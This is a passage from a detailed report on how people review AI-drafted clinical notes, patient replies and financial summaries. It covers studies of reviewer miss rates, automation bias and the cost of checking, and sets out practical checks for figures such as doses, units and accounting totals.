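| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

A fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is large, and O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite it as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to AI-generated notes. It does, but nearly nine tenths of the fall came before the physicians saw the notes. The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians then cut the remainder by about half, which corresponds to a miss rate of roughly 51%. (These are net figures, because editors can also introduce errors.)

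The transcriptionists' only task was editing, and they had the recording to work from. Much of what they corrected was also obvious, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". The physicians received an otherwise clean text with about two errors in it and presumably relied mainly on memory. Today's AI scribes, which draft a note from the recorded consultation, usually send the draft straight to the clinician. The physicians' 51% is therefore the more relevant figure, although it is based on only 41 errors.

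Nobody seems to have read some of the signed notes closely. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these easily visible marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

Other errors were harder to see. In one case the physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The result looked like a normal order for a regularly scheduled opioid.

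### How much automation bias explains

To show that reviewers accept errors because a machine produced them, a study must compare either right advice with wrong advice or wrong advice with no advice. Qazi and colleagues compared right and wrong advice, and an earlier experiment with radiologists made the same comparison more starkly.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) to rate, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No AI product was involved, so the experiment measured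 how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions, while incorrect support made participants less accurate than they were with no AI support. *Black Box Warning* describes a study from before LLMs in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

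Automation bias is therefore well established as a cause of bad decisions, but it is less certain that it explains the missed errors in drafts. Biro and colleagues list it as a possible reason for their results, and the physicians' high trust in the drafts is consistent with that explanation. But their study had no comparison group that could separate deference to AI from ordinary failure to notice errors.

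Clinicians in the paediatric trial left in most of the wrong expansions but not most of the unsupported additions, which fits poorly with the theory that they simply accept what the machine writes. A better version of the theory is that people defer more when checking is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this relationship, and it fits the trial if an invented finding is easier to recognize than a wrong expansion.

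Automation bias also can't explain the students' results on FinED-Bench. They missed about half the errors in the documents, even though they were looking for them and had no machine recommendation to defer to.

AHRQ describes functional fixedness, in which a plausible first answer makes people less likely to consider others, and confirmation bias, in which people examine a statement less closely when it agrees with what they already suspect. The ketoacidosis draft could well trigger both, because a stomach bug is a common and reasonable first guess for a sick child. AHRQ also mentions that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, which is called the generation effect. If clinicians stop writing their own notes, they may remember less about each patient, which could make an invented finding harder to catch, though none of the studies here tested that.

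### Fading attention and rare errors

People who monitor something for a long time without finding a problem tend to become less alert, which researchers call a vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suggest that this contributed to their results, since most of the drafts in their study were fine.

Their own design gives only weak support for the idea that attention fades. The physicians reviewed 18 messages, 4 of which (22%) contained an error, so the session was short and errors were frequent. The accounts of the study don't compare errors that came early with errors that came late, which a test of fading attention would need. Qazi and colleagues used just six cases, with half of the advice wrong, so attention had even less chance to fade. The students who read 100 financial documents may well have become tired, but nobody measured whether their results got worse.

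The automation complacency that AHRQ warns of could also build up over months of use, but a study that lasts an afternoon can't detect it.

Even a fresh reviewer could miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something.

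Errors are usually much more common in experiments that plant them than in real AI output. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures for AI-written clinical notes in which 1.47% of sentences contained invented information, and the notes wrongly left out the content of 3.45% of the transcript's sentences. If reviewers of text, like people searching images, miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, their miss rates would be higher in daily work than in experiments where a fifth or a half of the items are wrong.

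There are two reasons for caution. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty response, as someone editing a draft can until it is sent. It is also unclear whether rarity should be measured by sentence or by note. If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention and the inventions are spread evenly, about 36% of 30-sentence notes contain at least one, so errors are rare among sentences but not among notes. Nobody has shown which rate governs a reviewer's attention.

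The dictation study is consistent with the idea that reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. Transcriptionists faced about 38 errors per note and removed nearly all of them, while physicians faced about two and removed fewer than a third. But the errors left for the physicians were also harder to find, and the physicians most likely had less time. Errors also don't have to be rare for reviewers to miss them, since the students missed many in the FinED-Bench documents, which contained about four each.

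### Time pressure

Clinicians who use AI to save time have a reason to review its output quickly. AHRQ notes the irony that a tool meant to reduce effort may do so only if clinicians put less effort into checking it. Zhou and colleagues raise the same concern about dictated notes, and blanks left in signed notes suggest that some physicians hardly read them before signing.

None of these studies varied the time available, so none shows how many more errors reviewers would catch if they worked more slowly. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered the scores. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. A clinician with a full schedule may not have that long for each note, but the figure doesn't show whether those who took that long found the errors.

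In the dictation study, two trained annotators marked the errors in the notes for research, with a reference transcript and no patients waiting. On a sample of 33 notes, each annotator still missed about 22% of the errors that the other had found. Most of the errors that only one found were minor changes to ordinary words, but about a fifth involved clinical information. So more time and a reliable source probably reduce the miss rate a lot, but not to zero.

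### Errors in work made by people

Reviewers miss many errors in human work too. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to inspect it, taking steps to keep them from hurrying. Working alone, the students missed 37% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. Groups of three missed 17%, but their meetings only pooled the errors that members had already found alone.

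These inspectors had no AI output to defer to, and they knew their job was to find errors, of which there were plenty. Apparently, one person trying to be careful normally misses a third or more. The miss rate is close to the 39% for general errors in FinED-Bench and well below the two thirds in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. Automation bias may explain part of that second difference, but the physicians in the simulation were also answering patients rather than looking for errors, and the errors were of a different kind.

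Finished human documents also contain errors. In 50 real financial documents, He and colleagues counted 187 errors, or nearly four per document. Comparing reviewed AI output with an imagined error-free human version would be unfair.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues) made the fairer comparison, between discharge notes that emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital wrote with and without an LLM's draft. The notes written with the draft were more correct, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. That is probably too short to check a draft against a whole chart, so the reviewers may have missed a large share of the model's errors. The notes can still be better if the model makes fewer errors than a hurried physician does. Suppose a physician working alone leaves four errors in a note, while the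 model's draft has two and the reviewer misses one of them. The miss rate is 50%, but the reviewed note has three fewer errors than the one written without the draft.

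## Deciding what to check, who checks it and against what

Reviewers rarely have time to check every statement in every draft. Somebody therefore has to choose which statements get a proper check, and it is better to choose before the drafts arrive than to leave it to each reviewer at the end of a shift. There are four steps:

1. List the statements that the reader's decision depends on.
2. Rank them by the harm an error would do.
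3. For each statement, name what would expose an error in it.
4. Assign a person who can recognize the error, and give that person the material that exposes it.

The list of what to check should be based on the decision the document informs, because a list compiled from the draft will miss anything the draft omits. A lender needs to know a company's debt, its earnings and whether it depends on one customer, even if the summary mentions only the first two. A list can be reused for all documents of the same kind, so a clinic can write one for discharge letters and another for replies to patients.

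A statement belongs on the list if an error in it, even one wrong word, could change a decision. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave feedback on AI summaries of patient charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe" instead of "moderate". The grade affects whether doctors consider replacing the valve, so it ranks near the top of the list. A checker can find the error only by comparing the summary with the chart, but doesn't have to be a cardiologist. Anyone who can find the heart scan report and read the grade can do it.

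The ranking should also account for how soon someone would notice the error. A wrong dose may go unnoticed until it has harmed the patient, while a wrong appointment date is a nuisance that someone usually notices when the patient turns up.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get past review:

errors released = outputs × error rate × miss rate

Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies and 1% of the drafts contain an error. If reviewers miss two thirds of the errors, as the physicians did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, about 67 errors reach patients. If reviewers miss one fifth, 20 reach patients.

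Because the formula multiplies the three numbers, halving any one halves the result. A clinic can buy a better model, improve the review or use AI for fewer replies. But the numbers may not be independent. If reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a better model will help less than the formula predicts.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the real rate may be higher. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the study behind the 1.47% rate of invented sentences in clinical notes. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found that 44% of the invented ones could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If replies to patients had the same rates, 10,000 drafts of ten sentences each would contain about 650 invented sentences that could affect care, and reviewers who missed two thirds of them would release about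 430. Asgari and colleagues tested 18 configurations on notes, not replies, so a clinic would have to measure its own rate.

### Weighting errors by harm

The formula counts a misspelled greeting and a wrong dose equally. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to weight errors by harm. The researchers gave seven commercial AI scribes the same eight consultations, recorded with actors, and four doctors rated every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). A rating of 2 means negligible, and 4 means the error could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment.

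They then calculated two scores. The linear score is the rating, *w*. The exponential score is e^*w* − e, which comes to 4.67 for a rating of 2, 51.9 for a 4 and 146 for a 5. An error rated 4 counts twice as much as one rated 2 on the linear score and about eleven times as much on the exponential score.

Suppose each of the 10,000 drafts contains ten statements. An error in either of two would rate a 4, and an error in any of the other eight would rate a 2. The drafts contain 100 errors in total, spread evenly across the statements, so 20 are serious. Reviewers have time to check two statements per draft against the chart, and they miss one fifth of the errors in those. They only read the other eight, and miss two thirds of the errors there.

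| | Reviewers check two statements at random | Reviewers check the two serious statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious errors released | 11 | 4 |
| Minor errors released | 46 | 53 |
| All errors released | 57 | 57 |
| Total harm, linear score | 138 | 123 |
| Total harm, exponential score | 809 | 457 |

Both columns have the same amount of checking and the same number of released errors, but choosing the right statements to check cuts the serious errors by almost two thirds. Total harm falls by 11% on the linear score and 44% on the exponential one. Draper and colleagues based the exponential score on the assumption that a few serious errors matter more than many small ones, not on what happened to patients. Anyone designing a review has to make a similar judgement, but the same two statements come first on either score.

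The scribe results show that the ranking also has to account for frequency. The doctors rated 18.8% of invented statements and 17.6% of statements that contradicted the recording at 4 or more, but only 5.3% of omissions. However, omissions made up 84% of all errors, so they still accounted for 60% of the serious ones. A reviewer who checked every sentence of the notes but didn't look for omissions would have missed most of the serious errors.

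Draper and colleagues recommend looking first for the content scribes most often left out: the patient's worries and social circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms the patient reported. They also warn about plausible additions. In a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis the clinician had not made, typically benign enlargement of the prostate.

Some drafts also deserve more time than others. The median number of errors was 5 for a consultation about a rash, where the diagnosis was uncertain, and 0 for one about headaches, where the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan. Eight scenarios are too few to prove that uncertainty caused the errors, but uncertainty is a reasonable basis for deciding which drafts to check more thoroughly. Longer notes did not have significantly fewer serious errors, so length was no help in deciding this.

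### Which person and which material

Expertise can't replace the source, and the source can't always replace expertise. The table shows what each kind of error requires.

| Error | Example | Who can catch it | Material needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction within the output | Bids are opened the day before the deadline for submitting them | A careful non-expert | The output alone |
| Copying error | 86 kg instead of 68 kg | A careful non-expert | The source |
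| Invented figure | A cash flow figure that the filing does not contain | A careful non-expert | The whole source |
| Wrong period or unit | Nine-month revenue presented as the quarter's | Someone who can read the source's tables | The source, including column headings |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | "MS" expanded to multiple sclerosis for a patient with mitral stenosis | A clinician | The chart |
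| Wrong rule | A dose based on actual weight when the drug requires ideal weight | An expert, or a trained person who looks up the rule | Reference material and the source |
| Omitted risk | A summary without the departing customer | An expert | The whole source |
| Error in the source itself | A chart weight from a faulty scale | Someone with a reason to doubt the value | A second measurement or an independent record |

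Even an expert needs the chart to catch the wrong weight, but a careful clerk who has it can do so in seconds. An omitted risk is harder to catch because the reviewer needs both the filing and the expertise to judge what matters in it. A clerk with the full filing may not know that losing one customer could ruin the company, and an analyst who reads only the summary doesn't know that the customer is leaving.

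Sending everything to the most senior person is therefore wasteful. He and colleagues classed 54.5% of the errors in 50 real financial documents as general-knowledge errors, which they consider detectable by non-experts. A junior checker could look for these before an expert sees the document. But He and colleagues excluded balance sheets and income statements from their benchmark, because errors there often come from the underlying data and checking them can require extensive historical records. Neither a junior checker nor an expert would find those errors with only the document.

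### Testing access and expertise separately

Few studies give the same reviewers more material, or give the same material to reviewers with different expertise. Two studies of pharmacists come close, although the pharmacists checked prescriptions written by people, not AI.

Until October 2014, community pharmacists filling prescriptions from Chiba University Hospital in Japan did not receive the patients' laboratory results. *Usability assessment of drug-linking laboratory data listed on prescriptions for outpatients* (Yokoyama, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) compares the pharmacists' queries before and after the hospital began to supply the results with each prescription. Queries about laboratory data rose from 4 on about 239,000 prescriptions in the year before to 643 on about 246,000 in the first year after, and 132 of the 643 led to a change. In one case, a patient's results showed kidney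 function too poor for the anti-clotting drug dabigatran, and the doctor changed the drug.

The hospital supplied a standard list of 16 results with every prescription and also printed the results relevant to each drug next to it. About 95% of the changes came from the results printed next to the drug. Reviewers may therefore need the relevant part of the source next to the statement they are checking, not just permission to open the record. Other things could have changed between the two years, but a rise from 4 queries to 643 is hard to explain without the supplied results. Yokoyama and colleagues did not count the errors that pharmacists still missed, so the study doesn't give a miss rate.

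*The Role of Community Pharmacists* (Mongaret, Aubert and colleagues, 2020) compared community pharmacists with experts. Staff at 70 French pharmacies, who had the kidney results, found 99 problems in the prescriptions of 442 older patients with reduced kidney function. Expert pharmacists later reviewed the same records and found 184. According to the clinicians who assessed the problems, the community pharmacists identified 54.0% of the clinically relevant ones and the experts 84.7%. For painkillers, the experts found about ten times as many problems as the community pharmacists.

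Expertise may not explain the whole difference. The experts had no customers waiting, and they reviewed each record independently before settling disagreements. They also missed some problems. The community pharmacists reported 54 that the experts did not, though some of those may have been false alarms.

Expertise helps less once the reviewer has seen a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

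The material reviewers check against also affects their speed and accuracy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how people checked AI-generated answers using the whole source document, passages that a search tool retrieved from it, or explanations written by an LLM. Passages and explanations both made checking faster than the whole document did, but explanations also made people rely more on the answers and detect fewer of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones. A reviewer can probably use retrieved passages to find copying errors but needs the whole document to find omissions, because the search tool may not retrieve what the draft left out.

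### What checking costs

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much work AI-drafted replies to patients would leave for the clinician. They collected 146,000 portal conversations with 10,105 patients from one rural health system and used most of them to train models. On smaller test sets, they compared AI drafts with replies clinicians had written to the same messages, and counted what a clinician would have to delete and add.

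The best commercial model Seegmiller and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described the elements of a good reply. On 100 partly synthetic messages, the clinician would have kept about 20% of the text in its drafts, and the drafts covered about 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. Taking both measures into account, they estimated that the best models would reduce editing by 25–26%.

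Comparing a draft with the clinician's own reply probably overstates how much editing the draft needs. Using one clinician's reply as the draft for another reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians evidently differ a lot in what they would write, so a difference from the clinician's own reply is often not an error, and a reviewer who leaves acceptable wording alone will have less to do.

Other differences do matter. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

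According to the same account, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers have measured only the edits and plan to study time later. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, estimates that a clinician who has to edit 75% of a message may lose time, and that the share has to fall below 30% for a substantial benefit. A 25–26% reduction leaves about three quarters of the editing, which is close to the point where Burdick expects the time saving to disappear. Drafts seem to help more with short messages, where physicians who work with Burdick say they save about 25% of their time.

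### When a full check removes the saving

An AI draft saves time only if reading, checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the text. Suppose a clinician needs four minutes to write a reply, including looking things up, and two minutes to read and correct an AI draft. If checking one statement against the chart takes 30 seconds, checking four uses up the two minutes saved. Checking ten would bring the total to seven minutes, three more than writing the reply.

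The margin can be much smaller than that. In the South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, AI drafts reduced the median writing time by 37.5 seconds, so any additional check longer than that would cancel the saving.

When fully checking a draft takes more work than the draft saves, an organization can check less. This is reasonable if errors do little harm and the organization has estimated how many it will release. However, organizations often check less without anyone deciding to, because busy reviewers skip checks.

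Another option is to use AI for less. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* recommends written rules that separate permitted uses, such as drafting noncritical notes, from high-risk or prohibited ones, such as planning treatment without a clinician. Work on a single document can also be divided. For example, a model could draft the general advice in a discharge letter while the clinician writes the doses. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that where clinicians differ widely, a system could remind them of topics to cover and leave the writing to them.

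The last option is to write the text by hand. This makes most sense when errors in many of the statements would be serious and checking them takes an expert who has read the whole source. That expert has already done most of the work, so writing the text may add little more. Writing by hand is also safer only if the errors it leaves, weighted by harm, total less than those left after checking an AI draft.

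### The clinician as final safeguard

In medicine, the clinician who will use the draft is usually the one who checks it. All seven AI scribes that Draper and colleagues tested came with the condition that a qualified clinician review each note before it enters the record. People disagree about whether that clinician should be the final safeguard.

Supporters argue that the person who makes the medical decision should bear responsibility. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* holds physicians ultimately responsible for their decisions and considers human involvement the best way to protect patients and limit liability. It adds that models may lack context that clinicians weigh without noticing. *Harm Reduction Strategies* says a qualified clinician should validate all clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it. In a survey cited in EMARKETER's *Doctors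 and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, acknowledges that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend clinician review, but argues that such review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In one example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the endocrinologist considers it a harmless cyst. Accepting the result could lead to unnecessary care, but rejecting it means extra documentation and, if the tool was right, liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis. This gives the doctor a strong incentive to accept the tool's result even when it is probably wrong.

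Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues consider human oversight more symbolic than real, in a viewpoint article quoted in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a notice from a health information network. They want to move liability toward the organizations that design and deploy AI tools. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that a system relying on their constant availability is unrealistic.

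Some critics would give the clinician a smaller role. According to EMARKETER, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that AI alone could outperform physicians, whether or not they use AI, so keeping humans involved may make results worse. Their argument concerns diagnosis and treatment decisions, and it is weaker for a drafted note or reply when the clinician knows something the system was never given, such as what the patient said in the corridor.

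According to a commentary summarized in Duke Health's *Comment*, clinician review protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice.

The evidence best fits this conditional view. The physicians who missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts were qualified and had been asked to review them, so putting a clinician in charge is not enough. The pharmacists in Chiba caught far more once they had the laboratory results. Clinicians control few of these conditions, since their employer sets the workload and the software largely determines how easily they can see the source beside the draft. It is fair to hold clinicians responsible for approving a wrong dose if they had the chart open and time to read it. If they had neither, responsibility should fall mainly on whoever designed the review.

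## Checking the numbers

Each figure that a decision depends on should go through five checks, in order. The first two compare the figure with its source, the next two test it against other figures, and the last compares it with what is normal. The source checks come first because a correct calculation on a wrong input still gives a wrong answer.

| Check | What it catches | What passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
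| 1. Trace the figure to the source | Copying errors, swapped digits, invented figures | A figure from the wrong row or column, an error in the source |
| 2. Confirm the unit, the period and the patient or company | Pounds for kilograms, daily for weekly, thousands for millions | A wrong number with the right label |
| 3. Recompute derived figures | Arithmetic errors, results nobody updated after a correction | Wrong inputs, the wrong formula |
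| 4. Test totals and accounting identities | A wrong or missing item in a sum | Errors that cancel out, errors that scale every figure alike |
| 5. Compare with a plausible range | Most slips by a factor of ten or more | Any wrong figure that would be normal for someone else |

### The enoxaparin dose, check by check

In the opening example, an AI-drafted note gives a 68 kg patient's weight as 86 kg and orders enoxaparin at 1 mg per kilogram.

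A reviewer who has only the note will find nothing wrong using the last four checks. A dose of 86 mg and a weight of 86 kg are both ordinary for an adult. There is no total to test. Recomputing the dose gives 86 × 1 = 86, so the arithmetic is right. The unit is kilograms, and the name at the top is the right patient's. To find the error, the reviewer needs the weight recorded in the chart, which is 68 kg. At that weight the dose should be 68 mg, so the note's dose is 18 mg too high, or about 26%.

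The reviewer also has to confirm the dosing rule. The official US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), gives 1 mg/kg every 12 hours for treating a blood clot in a deep vein, so the patient would receive the extra 18 mg twice a day. Hospital patients with such a clot can also receive 1.5 mg/kg once a day, which is 102 mg at 68 kg. The dose for preventing clots after abdominal surgery is 40 mg once a day, whatever the patient weighs. A reviewer therefore needs to know why the patient is getting the drug before deciding which calculation to repeat.

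For patients below the kidney threshold described earlier, a creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min, the labeled treatment dose is still 1 mg/kg, but only once a day. If a note orders 68 mg every 12 hours for a 68 kg patient in this group, each dose is correct but the daily total is twice what it should be.

The error in the note, an excess of 18 mg, is large enough to matter. *Enoxaparin dosing and associated risk of in-hospital bleeding and death* (LaPointe, Chen and colleagues, 2007) covers 10,687 patients with unstable angina or a common type of heart attack. Nearly a fifth received more than 10 mg above the recommended dose. After adjustment for differences between the patients, their odds of major bleeding were 43% higher than those of patients who received the recommended dose, and their odds of death were 35% higher. These patients were also much older (a median of 78 against 66), and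 adjustment may not remove all the effects of frailty.

### Tracing a figure to where it began

The reviewer should trace a figure to the original measurement or filing, because a second AI summary or a copied-forward note may repeat the same mistake. It also helps to check how the original figure was obtained, since it may be an estimate. In Bailey and colleagues' Pennsylvania data, 47 reports of wrongly estimated weights gave enough detail to calculate the error, and 38 of those estimates were off by more than 10%.

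Patients' own statements are usually closer. Therre, Kindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of reliability of self-reported height and weight*, asked 730 patients for their weight and then put them on a calibrated scale. On average, patients understated their weight by about 1.5 kg, which would change an enoxaparin dose of 1 mg/kg by only 1.5 mg. But one patient was 26 kg too low and another 36 kg too high. (Therre and colleagues describe the 77% of patients who understated their weight as at risk of an overdose. This looks like a slip, since a dose based on too low a weight is too small.)

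If the drug is high-risk and the chart marks the weight as "stated" or "estimated", someone should weigh the patient.

### Units, periods and names

A reviewer who finds the number in the source also has to read the unit, column heading, date and name that go with it.

Mix-ups of pounds and kilograms accounted for 300 of the 1,291 reports that Bailey and colleagues analysed. Such a mix-up makes a weight wrong by a factor of 2.2. In one case, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kg for a patient who needed alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. The pharmacy prepared 90 mg instead of about 65 mg. The nurses verified the dose against the same wrong weight, and the patient bled into the chest.

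Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose a thousandfold. When the drug comes as tablets, the number needed often makes the error impractical to carry out. If a note says 100 mg of the thyroid drug levothyroxine instead of 100 micrograms, someone would have to hand over a thousand 100-microgram tablets. Injections for very small patients offer less protection, because even a large overdose can be a small volume. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* notes reports of 10-fold, 100-fold and even 1000-fold overdoses in newborn intensive care. Someone who reviews only text sees neither the tablets nor the syringe, so they need to check the unit of measurement deliberately.

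A methotrexate instruction can give the right number of milligrams but the wrong frequency. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take the drug once a week, and taking the weekly dose every day gives them seven times the intended amount. Spain asked for a European review in 2018 because serious and sometimes fatal overdoses continued despite earlier precautions, according to the *Methotrexate Article 31 referral public assessment report* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). RAPS's *EMA warns of dosing errors with methotrexate drugs* reports that one company's safety report alone contained 440 adverse reactions due to dosing errors.

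A range check is weak for methotrexate because some cancer patients properly take it more often and at higher doses. The UK regulator's notice, *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, describes measures that prompt staff to record which day of the week the patient takes the drug. A reviewer can apply the same idea to an AI-drafted letter by insisting on wording such as "10 mg once a week, on Mondays". "Methotrexate 10 mg" leaves the patient to guess how often to take it, and a reviewer can easily miss the error in "10 mg daily" because most tablets are taken daily.

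In finance, the usual confusions are between periods and between companies. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on questions about US company filings. Accuracy fell by 18.6% when the questions moved from a single document to one company's filings over several years, and by 14.4% when they moved to comparisons between companies. Mismatched years and companies were among the errors that became more common. When a summary compares years or competitors, it is therefore worth checking the column heading and company name behind every decisive figure.

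### Recomputing from the source

A reviewer should recompute a derived figure using inputs from the source. Recomputing it with the draft's inputs checks only the multiplication, as the 86 mg dose shows.

Recomputation can also reveal that someone corrected an input but not the values that depended on it. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a premature infant who weighed 0.58 kg needed potassium chloride at 1 milliequivalent (a unit for dissolved salts) per kilogram. A nurse mistakenly changed the weight to 6 kg and corrected it within the same minute, but the pharmacy had already used the wrong value and sent 6 milliequivalents, about ten times too much. The infant's heart slowed dangerously, and staff had to resuscitate the child. Anyone who checked the recorded weight afterwards would have found it correct, but multiplying it by the dosing rule would have given 0.58 milliequivalents instead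 of 6.

Recomputing a figure also requires the right formula. One example in *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) is a hedge fund that starts with $120 million and earns 35%. It charges a management fee of 2% on year-end assets, plus 20% of the profit remaining after that fee and a 5% minimum return. The investor's net gain is $32.21 million. If the 2% applied to the assets at the start of the year instead, the gain would be $32.88 million. Both results look reasonable, so a reviewer has to check the fund's terms to know which is right.

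Tang and colleagues reviewed 1,330 existing test questions on financial calculation and corrected the official answer to 95 of them and the wording of another 113. So when a recomputation disagrees with a draft, the draft may still be right. The reviewer first has to check that both used the same definition.

### The bookkeeper's test for swapped digits

When two versions of a number disagree, bookkeepers divide the difference by 9. If it divides exactly, someone may have swapped two adjacent digits.

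A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is worth 10*a* + *b*, and swapping the digits gives 10*b* + *a*. The difference is

(10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9*a* − 9*b* = 9(*a* − *b*)

which is always a multiple of 9. Swapping adjacent digits further to the left multiplies the difference by 10, 100 and so on, so the rule still holds. For example, 4,731 − 4,371 = 360 = 9 × 40. In the enoxaparin note, 86 − 68 = 18 = 9 × 2, and the 2 is the difference between the digits 8 and 6. For numbers with decimals, the reviewer counts in the smallest unit shown, so 15.2 and 12.5 differ by 27 tenths.

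A tenfold error passes the same test, because if the true number is *n* and the draft has 10*n*, the difference is 9*n*. Hundredfold and thousandfold errors give differences of 99*n* and 999*n*, which are also multiples of 9.

When someone swaps two adjacent digits or makes a tenfold slip in a whole number, the difference between the wrong and right figures is divisible by 9, but so is about one random difference in nine. Suppose a reviewer has 100 discrepancies, of which 10 come from swaps or slips. All 10 pass the divisibility test, and so do about 10 of the other 90. Passing therefore raises the chance that a discrepancy is a swap or a slip from 10% to about 50%, which makes it worth checking for those errors but doesn't prove that one occurred.

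A failed test is more conclusive. In the heparin case described earlier, the pharmacy had 82 kg for a patient who weighed 68 kg. The difference is 14, so a single swap can't explain it. The remainder can also be informative. In the hip joint example from FinED-Bench, the document had 1,042 where 10,428 was correct. The difference is 9,386, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, and 8 is the digit that went missing from the end. (Dropping a final digit *d* from a number turns 10*n* + *d* into *n*, a difference of 9*n* + *d*.)

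The test needs two versions of the number and doesn't show which is right. It was also designed for people copying figures by hand, and it isn't clear how often language models swap digits rather than make the other copying errors described earlier.

### Totals and accounting identities

Financial statements contain many figures that have to agree. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, lists the main relationships for testing automated verification of financial statements, and a person can use the same ones:

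- Assets equal liabilities plus equity.
- Net income is the same on the income statement and at the start of the operating section of the cash flow statement.
- Closing cash on the cash flow statement matches cash on the balance sheet.
- Last year's closing balances are this year's opening balances, unless the company has restated them.

Panda also compares net income with the change in retained earnings, the profits a company has kept. This comparison has to account for dividends, which reduce retained earnings. If a company earns $10 million and pays out $4 million, its retained earnings should rise by $6 million, and a reviewer who expects a $10 million rise will flag an error that isn't there.

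These tests catch an error in one figure when the other figures in the relationship are right. They miss errors that cancel out, and they can't test a line that the draft doesn't show. They also prove nothing if someone used the relationship to calculate a missing figure. If a filing gives assets and equity but not liabilities, a model may subtract equity from assets to get liabilities, and the balance sheet will then balance even if the assets figure is wrong.

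Rounding makes the tests less reliable. Five items of $1.4 million add up to $7 million, but if each is rounded to $1 million, they add up to $5 million. Reviewers have to tolerate rounding differences like this, so they will miss real errors of the same size.

Clinical documents have fewer totals, but a reviewer can often calculate one. A weekly dose of 10 mg of methotrexate is four 2.5 mg tablets, so four weeks' supply is 16 tablets. If the letter says "once weekly" and the prescription is for 112 tablets, the two conflict, because 112 tablets is four weeks' supply at a daily dose.

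### A financial case

Suppose a company files its accounts "in thousands of dollars". Revenue was 48,600 this year and 45,000 last year, and operating income was 3,402, which is 7% of revenue. Management expects this operating margin to fall by 2 percentage points next year. In an AI summary for a lender, revenue rose 8% to $48.6 billion and management expects the 7% margin to fall by 2%.

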